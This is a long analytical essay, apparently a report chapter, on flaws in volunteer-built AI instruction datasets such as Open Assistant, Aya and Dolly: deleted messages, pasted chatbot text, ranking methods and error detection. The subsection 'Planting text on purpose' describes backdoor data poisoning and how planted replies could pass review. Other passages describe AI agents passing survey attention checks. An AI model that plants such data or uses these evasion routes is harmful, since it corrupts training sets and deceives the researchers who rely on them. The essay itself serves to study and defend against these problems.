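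The first release has the same problem. On its discussion page, avacaondata asked in *Where is the missing data?* why only about 85,000 of the 161,443 messages had loaded. A maintainer answered that the default download contained only finished trees, which excluded deleted messages and spam. ZhaofengWu then pointed out that some messages in those trees were marked as deleted or lacked a positive review result. The maintainers didn't say whether they had intended this. They advised people to ignore such messages, including those with an empty review result, which had not received enough reviews to pass or fail.

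Kilcher and colleagues write that the project keeps deleted messages but doesn't export them for training. However, a developer who trains on the full default version of either release will include some of them. They are easy to filter out because each message is labeled with its deletion status and review result, but only people who know about the problem will do so. The deleted text also stays public, which matters most when a moderator deleted it for revealing somebody's phone number.

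A maintainer also suggested that developers could use the rejected messages as bad examples when training a reward model. This makes sense for the advertisement, but the mislabelled Spanish answers would teach the model to give good Spanish answers low scores. Developers would need to separate the two first.

The card's other descriptions also need checking. It describes a file of 64,592 opening prompts as coming only from finished trees and trees waiting in the lottery, but there are just 58,404 such trees, each with one opening prompt.

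### Why toxicity scores can't replace review

A classifier can score messages far faster than people can read them, which makes automated screening attractive. Kilcher and colleagues examined how closely the scores from one classifier, Detoxify, matched the judgments of the project's human reviewers. Detoxify estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on somebody's identity. The comparison covered the first release's messages in the languages Detoxify could handle, which were English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian. These messages made up over 83% of the total.

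In one test, on 115,153 messages, they compared Detoxify's scores with three labels that people had applied: hate speech, sexual content and "not appropriate". Each label correlated with at least one of Detoxify's categories. In another, they left out unfinished trees and compared the average scores of 3,422 messages that had failed review or been removed by moderators with those of 71,359 that had survived. The deleted messages scored higher in all six categories, including these three:

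| Category | Average score, deleted messages | Average score, retained messages |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 1.965% | 0.574% |
| Identity attack | 0.651% | 0.121% |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.177% |

Kilcher and colleagues conclude that the moderation worked. The comparison shows that people and the classifier tended to object to similar messages, but it can't show how much bad text the reviewers missed, because nobody checked the retained messages for it.

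The scores of the deleted messages are also very low. Their average of about 2% for obscenity could mean that one message in fifty is grossly obscene and the rest are clean, in which case an obscenity filter would catch only that one. Lowering the filter's threshold wouldn't help much, because harmless text gets small scores too. The German recommendation for streaming equipment scored 0.64% for obscenity, slightly above the average for retained messages.

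Kilcher and colleagues accept that toxicity scores alone can't determine which messages are unsuitable. The advertisement for cheap followers and the false explanation about boiling water, for example, are both polite. They suggest factual errors and poor grammar as possible reasons for deleting messages that aren't toxic. Some of the deleted messages were acceptable replies that were deleted only because the message above them was.

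Detoxify also couldn't score the dataset's other 30 languages, many of which had very few reviewers and needed the help most. Detoxify would be more useful for deciding what moderators should read first, since threatening messages need attention sooner than dull ones.

### Planting text on purpose

Most spam is easy to recognise, but someone who wants to change how a model behaves has good reason to make their messages look like ordinary, helpful replies. In this kind of attack, called data poisoning, someone adds examples to a training set so that the model learns something its developers didn't intend. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a request contains a particular trigger.

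*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a few planted examples can compromise a model even when the dataset is large. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In every case, 250 planted documents compromised the model to a similar degree, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

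Those experiments were on pretraining, while developers use volunteers' conversations mainly for fine-tuning. The same paper reports that the pattern also held in fine-tuning, so adding more clean examples may not offer much protection there either. But the figure of 250 comes from the pretraining experiments, and a fine-tuning attack could need more or fewer examples.

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes fine-tuning as the more widely studied target and arguably the more accessible. It also reviews the earlier finding about a near-constant number of documents, but this is the same kind of evidence again and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

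An attacker would have little trouble writing enough text in a volunteer project. For example, one very active contributor could write 250 messages, which would be 0.12% of Open Assistant's second release. If reviewers rejected planted messages as reliably as the spam in the three-reviewer calculation, the attacker would have to submit about 2,400 to get 250 through, and would probably attract a moderator's attention before finishing. But a planted reply that answers the question sensibly isn't spam by the project's definition, and a conscientious reviewer would let it pass.

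Author records are probably more useful than the spam question for finding planted messages. Each message in the dataset has an identifier for its author's account, so anyone who finds one planted message can look up other messages from that account. An attacker could avoid this by using many accounts. Developers who keep only the prompts, as the Olmo 3 team did, also discard anything planted in the volunteers' replies. Kilcher and colleagues report no deliberate poisoning in Open Assistant, but they don't describe any test for it.

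## Contributions copied from chatbots

Reviewers can settle by majority vote whether a reply is good, but they don't see where it came from. Those who rejected the advertisement under the egg question would probably have accepted the reply pasted from ChatGPT, since it is relevant, accurate, polite and free of typing errors.

### Reasons to reject a good answer

Anyone who wants a chatbot's answers can get them directly from the chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) make this point in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* about paid crowdsourcing, where a researcher who unknowingly buys machine text probably pays more than the chatbot would have cost. A volunteer project has the same problem, though it uses up people's time rather than money.

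Pasted chatbot text also makes a dataset less varied. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, collected summaries of medical abstracts and measured how much pairs of them shared the same words in the same order. The score was 45.6% for summaries that a classifier labelled machine-written and 27.1% for the rest. When both replies to a prompt in a conversation tree come from the same chatbot, they differ little, so a reward model learns little from how volunteers rank them.

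People who write from memory tend to make different mistakes from one another, so a ranker who sees two conflicting replies has a reason to check them. If a chatbot is wrong about boiling water, everyone who pastes from it may submit the same wrong answer, and rankers could take the agreement as confirmation. A reply pasted in early 2023 also preserves the errors of a model that developers replaced long ago.

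The provider's terms are another problem, and had made the first Dolly hard to use commercially. Databricks knew that its Alpaca data was machine-written and could start again without it. But if a project has a few thousand unmarked ChatGPT replies among 150,000 messages, its maintainers don't know which ones to remove.

### What Open Assistant did in 2023

Open Assistant's written ban on pasting from ChatGPT covered only unedited text, so a volunteer who changed a few words had arguably complied. Kilcher and colleagues report that the project banned users it caught posting ChatGPT responses and deleted their contributions. It also searched for and removed messages containing phrases such as "as a large language model" or "knowledge cutoff after September 2021". The team hoped that down-votes would deal with some of the remaining generic replies.

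A phrase filter catches contributors who paste chatbot answers without reading them. But an ordinary answer may contain none of the filtered phrases, and a contributor who notices one can easily delete it. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) records an online survey participant pasting text that included "Ask ChatGPT", a pop-up label in ChatGPT's interface, and removing those words before submitting the answer.

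The filter could also match answers that volunteers had written themselves. Open Assistant instructed volunteers who answered medical, legal and other high-risk questions to warn the user that, "as a language model", the assistant could be mistaken. If a volunteer followed this instruction but wrote "as a large language model", the answer would have matched the filter.

Kilcher and colleagues admit that these measures "cannot remove all ChatGPT-generated content" and that the data may need more filtering. They don't say how many users they banned or how many messages the searches removed, so readers can't estimate how much is left. The problem is chatbot text that volunteers pasted in without saying so, not machine text in general, since the project released some synthetic messages of its own.

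### How often paid workers use chatbots

The first measurement came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Around 1 June 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues paid workers $1 each to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words, and collected 46 summaries from 44 people. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written for the same task before ChatGPT existed. It labelled 21 of the 46 (46%) as machine-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%.

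The team had also recorded keystrokes, and five summaries involved no pasting. The classifier labelled all five as human. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged a third of honest writers would still clear all five about 13% of the time.

A month later, the larger team repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific, a platform built for academic research, and estimated that 33% to 35% of the summaries were machine-written. Summarising a medical abstract is hard for people and easy for a chatbot, so these rates may not carry over to other work. But Veselovsky and his co-authors warn that any writing task is vulnerable if workers can use its instructions as a chatbot prompt. Replying as the assistant in Open Assistant is such a task, since the volunteer is given a prompt to answer.

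Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed Prolific participants, 34% of whom said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to the abstract, simulated AI answers were more uniform and more positive than answers people had written before ChatGPT. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that the sample was about 800 people, of whom roughly a quarter used such help sometimes and fewer than 10% very frequently. Because the 34% is a share of people, many of whom used models only sometimes, the share of answers written with such help is presumably lower.

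Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. They looked mainly for participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together.

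The studies used different tasks and detection methods, so they do not establish a trend in which Prolific improved and MTurk collapsed. They do show that rates of AI use differ between groups of crowdworkers, and a rate from either platform is a poor guide to how often unpaid volunteers use AI.

### Answers with no person behind them

In all of these cases a person was, or seemed to be, at the keyboard. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes whole surveys by itself, keeping its answers consistent with an invented age, income and education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. Passing such checks therefore no longer proves that a respondent is human, though the study doesn't measure how many respondents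 are programs.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that watches for fakes. They also complain that others can't test Westwood's claims because he withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction between completing a survey and keeping up an account seems right. A project that let people join with only a Discord account, as Aya did at first, presumably had fewer defences than a survey company.

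Two attempts to count these programs in 2026 got different results. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of 400 from MTurk. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) flagged between 6% (Prolific) and 41% (MTurk) across seven platforms. They also flagged 2.4% of 211 people who took the survey in person, and caution that people who look things up or paste text might fail the tests too.

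Zhang and Walatka's team think undetected programs are probably rare, partly because of cost. One specialist who knew all the tests built a program that they never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run and participants earned $1. That argument applies to people who take surveys for money, but much less to an open dataset, where somebody who wants to plant text doesn't expect to be paid.

### Why volunteers may differ

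None of these studies covered unpaid contributors to an open assistant. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed researchers about this problem, provides the closest evidence, though only incidentally. Nine of its 155 unpaid respondents (5.8%) said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. The survey hadn't told them not to, and people who study crowdsourcing are hardly typical volunteers, so the figure is weak evidence at most.

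Volunteers lack the most obvious motive for copying from chatbots, which is to earn more per hour. Many Open Assistant volunteers cared about the project, and pasting from ChatGPT defeated its purpose. But writing assistant replies earned extra points and was also the task on which a chatbot saved the most effort. Some volunteers may even have thought they were helping, since the chatbot's answer was better than what they would have written.

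Language is another likely reason. Users most often told Zhang, Xu and Alvero that they needed help expressing their thoughts. Most contributors to Aya's English section were writing in a second language, and they could use a chatbot to polish a sentence without feeling that they had cheated. I would guess that chatbot use was less common than on MTurk and concentrated in long factual replies, but no published measurement supports or contradicts this.

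### What researchers look for

Velutharambath's team surveyed 155 people, most of whom study language technology, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen responses they believed came from a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. Researchers who worry about the problem were more likely to respond, which would raise the overall figure, while undetected cases would lower it.

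The 44 relied mostly on impressions. Twenty-eight mentioned an AI-like writing style, and 28 mentioned unusually fast completion. Nineteen noticed overly fluent or generic answers, 14 noticed that different workers' answers were very similar, and 14 noticed formatting typical of chatbots. Nine heard it from the workers themselves, and only five used automatic detectors.

Most of those signs would be useless for judging assistant replies. Open Assistant asked its volunteers to be polite, correct their typos, break long answers into paragraphs and format lists with Markdown, which is a sign of chatbot text in a survey. Replies that followed these guidelines well looked like ChatGPT's, so a reviewer who judged by style would have suspected the best writers first.

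Twenty-five of the researchers excluded suspect answers, 12 kept them with a label, and six kept them with no special treatment. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, and seven withheld payment, which is a harsh penalty to base on an impression of style.

### Warnings and disabled pasting

Forty-one of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions. Warnings were the most common (21), followed by attention checks (19), disabled pasting (10) and CAPTCHA puzzles (6). The best test of warnings and disabled pasting is still the 2023 Prolific experiment, in which Veselovsky and colleagues divided 720 workers among nine versions of the summarising task. These are the classifier's estimates of how many summaries were machine-written:

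| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A plain prohibition combined with an obstacle cut the classifier's estimate of AI use by over 40%. The gentler request alone had no clear effect. The prohibition alone reduced the estimate by about an eighth, but it reduced the share of workers who admitted using AI from 15.8% to 3.0%. The samples were small, but the prohibition seems to have made people hide their AI use more than it made them stop.

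Warnings may also affect honest workers. Among summaries that the classifier labelled human, those written under the prohibition retained 6.2% less of the abstracts' essential information. On Prolific, none of the 50 participants who received Xu and Malkin's request were flagged, compared with four of the 50 who did not receive it, a difference small enough to be chance.

Disabling pasting blocks the easiest way to copy a chatbot's answer, but it also means that pasting can no longer be used to detect copying. When Xu and Malkin disabled it on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of 51 participants still used AI. Useless answers also became a problem, with 29.4% of participants giving responses such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. About 14% sent no keystroke data, possibly because they had switched off the script that blocked pasting. In an instruction dataset, the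 block would also hinder people with good reasons to paste, such as a volunteer who tests code before submitting it or a Databricks employee supplying a Wikipedia passage.

### Timing and keystroke records

Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. Fast completion is a popular sign of AI use, but it may miss people who copy from a chatbot because moving text between two windows takes time.

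A minimum completion time can still catch answers submitted faster than anyone could have written them. Veselovsky's team flagged anyone who finished faster than a person reading 400 words a minute and typing 80. The minimum is two minutes and 15 seconds for a 400-word abstract and a 100-word summary, but only 23 seconds for the egg question and the chatbot's 27-word reply. Someone who opened ChatGPT, pasted the question and copied the answer back could easily take longer and avoid being flagged.

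Paste records are more informative, provided that the rule for flagging participants is narrow. Nearly a third of Xu and Malkin's participants copied or pasted something at least once, and *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to do so. Xu and Malkin therefore flagged participants only if they both copied the survey's text and pasted at least ten words from outside, or if they pasted for every open question. This rule would still flag someone who drafts everything in a word processor, and it would miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin doubt that people would bother to retype, but it could be well worth the trouble for an assistant reply that would otherwise need half an hour of research.

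Switching between browser tabs is a much poorer sign of copying. Counting tab switches gave the same result as Xu and Malkin's main rules for 79.9% of participants, but flagging nobody would have matched the rules for 76.9%, because they flagged only 46 of the 199 participants.

A project can use keystroke records only if it collects them while people write. It must also tell contributors about the collection and store fairly personal data about how each of them types. Developers who download a finished dataset have only the text, so they cannot use this method.

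### Automatic detectors

Text classifiers are the only one of these tools that works after text has been submitted. The classifier Veselovsky's team trained for the Prolific study had precision above 99% and recall above 96.5% in validation, but the task was easy because it involved only 16 abstracts, one kind of writing and two known models. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries in the team's earlier test. When the team ran both detectors on the 720-worker study, their results differed for roughly one summary in seven. An open assistant dataset, by contrast, covers any subject in dozens of languages, and contributors could have used any chatbot.

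Newer error rates look better, but most are for detecting programs that take surveys, which can be identified by how they type and click. Retraction Watch reports that Prolific's checker caught all 125 AI-completed surveys in the company's 2026 test and flagged none of the 124 human ones. Westwood points out that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific hasn't released the tool. Of the 12 tests that Zhang and Walatka's team tried, only five separated people from programs well, and more than 16% of real people failed some of the others. The team says its tests may miss people who use AI to improve their own answers. For pasted text alone, Velutharambath and colleagues conclude from recent research that detection is not yet reliable and gets much worse when someone paraphrases the text or mixes it with their own.

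A project should trust a detector's flags less when fewer replies are copied. Suppose a detector catches 90% of copied replies and wrongly flags 2.4% of honest ones, a figure borrowed from the rate at which people failed Zhang and Walatka's tests. If 3,000 of 10,000 replies are copied, it flags 2,700 of them and 168 honest replies, so about 6% of its flags are wrong. If only 500 are copied, it flags 450 of them and 228 honest replies, so about a third of its flags are wrong.

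Open Assistant's penalty would make false flags more harmful. Somebody who writes 50 honest replies has a 70% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. Banning people after one flag would therefore remove most of the project's prolific honest writers, along with all their work. Moderators should use flags, like high places on the Trollboard, only to choose whose messages to read.

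### When AI help is acceptable

Some researchers think a ban is the wrong aim. Veselovsky and colleagues warn "not to conflate LLM use with cheating", and ask whether text is synthetic if its writer used a spellchecker. The summaries they classed as machine-written also kept more of the essential information than the human ones (40.1% against 31.2%), so the workers who used AI did better if the goal was a good summary.

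Of the 120 researchers who told Velutharambath's team when AI help was acceptable, only 14 said never. Sixty-one accepted it in some situations, most often for polishing language, and ten mentioned factual tasks. In Zulkey's article, Xu, one of the researchers who reported the 34% figure, similarly distinguishes using a model to express a view one already holds from asking it to supply the view.

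For instruction data, the case for allowing chatbot help is much stronger for responses than for prompts. Prompts are useful as a sample of what people want to know, and a chatbot's guess at that is a poor substitute. Responses are supposed to be correct, so a volunteer who drafts the egg answer with a chatbot, looks up the boiling point and fixes any mistakes has made a useful contribution. Pasting the draft unread adds nothing that a developer couldn't generate. Aya already relied partly on human correction when it asked people to fix machine-translated pairs, and everyone knew where those pairs came from.

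It is hard to get people to disclose that they used a chatbot. Of the 31 workers flagged by Veselovsky's strictest checks, only 11 admitted using AI, although the questionnaire promised that their answers wouldn't count against them. Under a ban like Open Assistant's, a volunteer who answered honestly would have lost their account. A box marked "I used AI for this", with a space for the model's name and no penalty for ticking it, would probably get more truthful answers. Each developer could then decide what to exclude, including companies that can't accept a particular provider's terms. Some people would still leave the box empty, so the publisher couldn't guarantee that the remaining text was all written by humans.

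## How responses are rated, ranked and corrected

A response that is human-written and free of spam can still be a poor answer. Volunteer projects asked people to score each other's work, rank competing responses, or rewrite the ones they thought were weak. Other researchers have continued to find and correct errors in the datasets since their release.

### What Open Assistant's reviewers judged

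Open Assistant's labelling form had yes-or-no questions about spam and guideline violations, as well as five-point scales. The scales ran from low to high quality, serious to humorous, ordinary to creative, rude to polite, and violent to harmless. Only the quality scale measured how good a reply was. The others mainly help developers who want a particular style.

Kilcher and colleagues defined quality as how well a message followed the guidelines, and told reviewers to prioritize accuracy and helpfulness in assistant replies. The guidelines also covered spelling, formatting and warnings about dangerous subjects. Reviewers gave one score for all of this, so a 3 could mean an accurate reply with no paragraph breaks or a well-formatted one that answered only half the question.

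Averages also hide disagreement. If the software spreads the five points evenly between 0 and 1, the sample message's average of 0.416 could come from ratings of 2, 3 and 3, where all three reviewers found the message mediocre, or from 1, 2 and 5, where one reviewer thought it excellent and another thought it terrible.

Ranking removes one source of noise, because a harsh reviewer and a generous one can still agree that reply A is better than reply B. The ranking rules also put accuracy and helpfulness first, and volunteers had to penalise missing warnings, poor formatting and padding. A reply that admits not knowing the answer belongs below a correct one and above a wrong one. For the egg question, "I'm not sure, sorry" should therefore rank above the confident claim that water boils hotter at altitude.

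On the ranking page, volunteers could mark all the replies as factually incorrect, because a ranking puts one reply first even when every reply is wrong.

### Turning several rankings into one

Several people ranked each set of replies, and they often disagreed. Open Assistant merged their rankings using a variant of ranked pairs, a voting rule also known as Tideman's method. The rule first counts how many people preferred each reply in every possible pair. It then goes through the pairs from the most lopsided result to the closest, locking in each result unless it contradicts those already locked in.

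Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three put both A and B above C, and two of the three put A above B. The rule locks in A over C and B over C first, then A over B. These preferences don't conflict, so the merged ranking is A, B, C.

Majority preferences don't always form a consistent ranking. Suppose nine volunteers rank three replies to the egg question, where A recommends boiling the eggs longer, B recommends a pressure cooker and C suggests scrambling them instead.

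| Volunteers | Their ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

B beats C by 7 to 2, A beats B by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. These majority preferences form a circle, although no single volunteer's preferences do. Ranked pairs starts with the widest majority, so it locks in B over C, then A over B. It skips C over A, the narrowest majority, because adding it would complete the circle. The result is again A, B, C.

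With only three rankings, this rule can't break a circle among three replies, in which each beats the next. Every win in the circle must be two to one, because if one were unanimous, at least one volunteer's own preferences would have to be circular. The majorities are therefore equally strong, and the outcome depends on a tie-break that Kilcher and colleagues don't describe. The problem was probably rare, because the published settings allowed at most two replies to a message, and with two replies the merged ranking is just the majority choice. Some earlier trees had more replies per message.

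The published rank doesn't show whether a reply won by three votes to none or by two to one, so a reward model trained only on ranks treats close and unanimous votes the same.

Volunteers ranked human-written replies, whereas OpenAI's labelers ranked the output of the model OpenAI was training. Kilcher and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their models less consistently than it did OpenAI's, and suspect that the difference in what was ranked is part of the reason.

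### How Aya scored its contributors

Aya had no ranking task. Its contributors gave existing pairs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and could then edit them. Someone else compared each edit with the earlier version and rated it from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning no noticeable difference. Reviewers who gave a rating below 5 could edit the text again.

Reviewers saw the editor's name next to the edit. Contributors in some languages met online every week or two, so a reviewer might well have hesitated to give a rating of 1 to someone they knew.

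The quality score that Aya later added to its leaderboard combined these judgments. Singh and colleagues calculated this Aya Score for each contributor as follows:

Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

E is the number of edits the person made, and Q is the average rating of those edits. C is the number of original pairs the person wrote, T is the number of those that other people voted on, and T₊ is the number that received a thumbs-up. Someone with 100 edits averaging 4.5 and 200 originals with 80% approval scores 1.5 × 100 + 0.8 × 200, or 310. Edits that average 3 add nothing to the score, which is sensible because they didn't improve the text. Raising the average from 3.5 to 4.5 triples the points for each edit.

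Volume still counts for a lot. A contributor with 1,000 originals and 50% approval scores 500, while one with 400 originals and perfect approval scores 400. The formula also applies the approval ratio to all of a person's pairs, including those nobody voted on. If reviewers have seen only three of someone's 1,000 pairs and approved all three, the other 997 count in full.

### What happened to the edits

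Aya's five-character minimum for edits could exclude small but important corrections. Changing "hotter" to "cooler" takes three substitutions, and correcting a wrong date may take one or two. Either correction would have been left out of the dataset if the editor changed nothing else, but included if the editor also added an unnecessary sentence.

Singh and colleagues released all the original pairs along with the qualifying edits, so the uncorrected versions stayed in the dataset. A developer who uses the whole dataset may train a model on both a mistake and its correction.

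### Quality, or a taste for length

Singh and colleagues compared their data sources by approval ratio, which is the number of thumbs-up votes divided by all thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. They calculated it for the 40 datasets with at least 20 votes.

| Source of the examples | Average approval ratio |
|---|---|
| Original Aya pairs | 0.81 |
| Machine-translated datasets | 0.70 |
| Datasets fitted into templates | 0.66 |
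| xP3, an earlier multilingual collection made with templates | 0.50 |

The order is believable, and the gap of 0.31 between the original pairs and xP3 is hard to dismiss. The smaller differences are less certain, since a ratio from 20 votes could easily be off by 0.2. The voters also belonged to the community that wrote the original pairs, and may have preferred text that followed the conventions they had learned.

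Aya's guidelines defined a good pair as one with full sentences and a reasonable length, and encouraged editors to add detail because many existing answers were single words. A reviewer who followed them could vote down "Lima" as an answer to "What is the capital of Peru?" xP3's poor result may therefore be partly due to short answers rather than wrong ones.

Longer examples tended to win more approval. Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.27 between the combined length of prompt and response and the approval ratio, so length accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in approval (0.27 squared). They conclude that longer prompts and responses are important, which goes too far. Longer answers may be better because they explain more, or reviewers may have rewarded length because the guidelines asked for it.

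Length is measured in characters, and Japanese needs far fewer of them than English to say the same thing. If reviewers in some languages also rated more generously than those in others, the correlation could partly reflect differences between languages.

Responses became much longer after the Aya Score was introduced. Edited responses were on average 25% longer than the versions they replaced, and 40% longer for original Aya pairs. But a guideline that came with the score urged people to turn short answers into sentences or paragraphs. The added length shows that contributors followed instructions, but it is weak evidence that the answers improved.

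The Aya paper gives an example of an edited response. Someone had asked what "to crave" means and received a correct one-line definition. The edited response runs to several sentences and includes a warning that craving can lead to unhealthy behaviour. A learner of English might like the extra context, but the original definition had already answered the question.

Readers don't always prefer longer answers. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, asked 411 finance professionals to compare three models' answers to questions about companies. The most concise model, which averaged 315 words in the pilot round, won 37.0% of the votes across the study, while the wordiest, which averaged 696 words in the pilot, won 27.1%. The models also differed in layout and content, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone. The professionals often praised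 depth of information as well as brevity, and what they considered brief depended on the question.

Singh and colleagues report no direct test of whether Aya's reviewers preferred longer answers. Aya could have shown reviewers two versions of an answer, one padded with sentences that added nothing, and checked whether they approved of the padded version more often.

### One honest mistake, 3,684 times

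Scores can miss entries in the wrong format, such as the Aya contributor's 3,684 entries that continued a text instead of answering a request. The writing may have been good, and a reviewer who was also new to the format might have approved it. Even mostly negative votes might not have kept the score low. If all the entries were originals and only 20% of the votes were positive, the contributor would have scored 737, more than someone with 500 faultless pairs.

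A writer also can't tell from a thumbs-down what is wrong. After the first ten entries, this contributor needed a short message explaining that a prompt should contain a request. Aya held weekly introductory meetings with good and bad examples, but attendance was optional.

Mistakes of this kind are at least easy to repair, because one fix works for every entry. If a contributor got a different fact wrong in each entry, somebody would have to check the entries one by one.

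### Searching for errors with a model

Nobody can reread hundreds of thousands of examples, so researchers have looked for ways to find the suspicious ones automatically. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *DONKII*, built a benchmark for such methods. They sorted the errors they found in instruction data into six types:

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrect output | A three-letter abbreviation when the prompt asked for two letters |
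| Facts and mathematics | An average of 6.4 for five numbers that add up to 34 |
| Noise | A response that repeats the instruction |
| Underspecified input | A request to average some numbers, without the numbers |
| Wrong medium | A request to identify a bird in a picture, put to a text-only model |
| Formatting | Missing spaces between words |

None of the three datasets that Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested contains volunteer-written assistant conversations. The Public Pool of Prompts (P3) consists of existing language datasets that contributors fitted into templates. The researchers planted errors in it, for instance by swapping responses between items. For Super-Natural Instructions, another templated collection, they compared the text before and after the dataset's peer review. For Alpaca, they compared the model-written original with a version that volunteers had cleaned.

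Even experts found it difficult to decide what counts as an error. Peer review had changed outputs in 455 of the Super-Natural Instructions tasks, but the three annotators agreed for only 17 of them that at least 90% of the changed items had contained an error. The annotators sometimes missed crucial details and revised their verdicts after discussion. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of how many errors a dataset had.

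All four detection methods train a language model on the dataset and record the probability it gives to each token of each response. A response that the model keeps finding improbable is suspect. Suppose a response has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The methods differ in how they summarise these numbers:

- Average probability is 0.675.
- Minimum probability is 0.1.
- Perplexity is about 2, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.
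- Area under the margin compares each token with the likeliest alternative, and averages the differences.

Each method repeats its calculation for every pass through the data, averages the results and sorts the items from most to least suspicious. Weber-Genzel and colleagues scored the sorted lists by average precision, which is high when the real errors are near the top. A random order scores about the same as the share of errors in the list. These are the results, in percent, with the model size they recommend trying first:

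| Dataset | Random order | Average probability | Perplexity | Minimum probability | Area under the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 (planted errors) | 50.0 | 81.7 | 76.1 | 51.2 | 53.6 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 34.9 | 42.4 | 31.8 | 30.2 | 29.8 |
| Alpaca | 45.1 | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.8 | 51.4 |

Average probability did best overall, reaching 84.3%, 48.1% and 55.4% with the best model size for each dataset. Minimum probability likely does badly because it is normal for a good answer to contain one surprising token, such as a rare name or an exact number.

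Planted errors were much easier to find than natural ones. On Super-Natural Instructions, three of the four methods did worse than a random order. On Alpaca, the best result was only about ten points above chance, so someone checking items in that order would still read many good ones.

Volunteers' text could be even harder to judge by probability. A model assigns low probability to an original poem, which may be excellent, and can assign high probability to a common misconception because it appears so often in its training data. Average probability identified Alpaca's factual errors better than chance, but there were only 14 of them.

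Grouping items may help find repeated mistakes. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues combined the scores for all the items in each Super-Natural Instructions task, average precision rose to 69.3%, though a random order would probably also have scored higher with grouped items. A volunteer project could group its items by author. That might have revealed the contributor with 3,684 misformatted entries, if most others had used the right format.

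### Repairing Dolly

Many of the Wikipedia passages in Dolly still contain reference numbers in square brackets, which Dolly's dataset card recommends removing. These numbers do little harm in a passage that the model only reads, but if they appear in a response, the model learns to produce numbers that refer to nothing. A script can delete them in seconds, but deleting every bracketed number would also damage computer code, which often uses them to pick out an item in a list.

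Other faults require someone to read the entry. The community around Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, went through Dolly, corrected entries by hand and published a cleaned version. Cleanlab, which makes software for finding errors in datasets, published automatic flags for Dolly entries that looked bad. Finding errors in a well-known dataset helps both companies advertise their software, though that doesn't make their corrections wrong. The number of flags depends on where the company set its threshold, so a developer should treat them as a list of things to check and read a sample before deleting anything.

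Aya's organisers repaired Dolly in another way when they turned 200 of its prompts into a multilingual test. They had a model translate the prompts, then paid professional editors 30 Canadian dollars an hour to correct the translations in six languages. One prompt asked whether "bleak" or "weary" is a species of fish. The Spanish translation used the words for "discouraged" and "tired", so the question no longer had a correct answer.

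The translated Russian prompts needed substantial rewriting, while most of the French ones needed only minor edits. The editors changed a similar share of prompts in both languages, 86.5% in Russian and 84.5% in French, but Singh and colleagues' score for how much of the wording changed was 37.43 for Russian and 5.56 for French.

In a newer approach, people criticise answers and a language model rewrites them. Ling and colleagues told a model to improve answers using either the finance professionals' written comments or only their votes. Another 100 professionals then compared the old and new versions without knowing which was which. They preferred both kinds of revision to the answers that the first group had liked best, mainly where those had been weak. Comments led to improvements that drew more on knowledge of finance, while votes worked better for removing irrelevant material.

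Each evaluation took the professionals under five minutes, so the method is much cheaper than commissioning new answers from experts. However, Ling and colleagues started with model-written text. Using the method on Dolly or Open Assistant would turn human-written responses into partly machine-written ones, and companies that chose those datasets for their provenance could use them with less confidence.

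### How well AI reviewers agree with people

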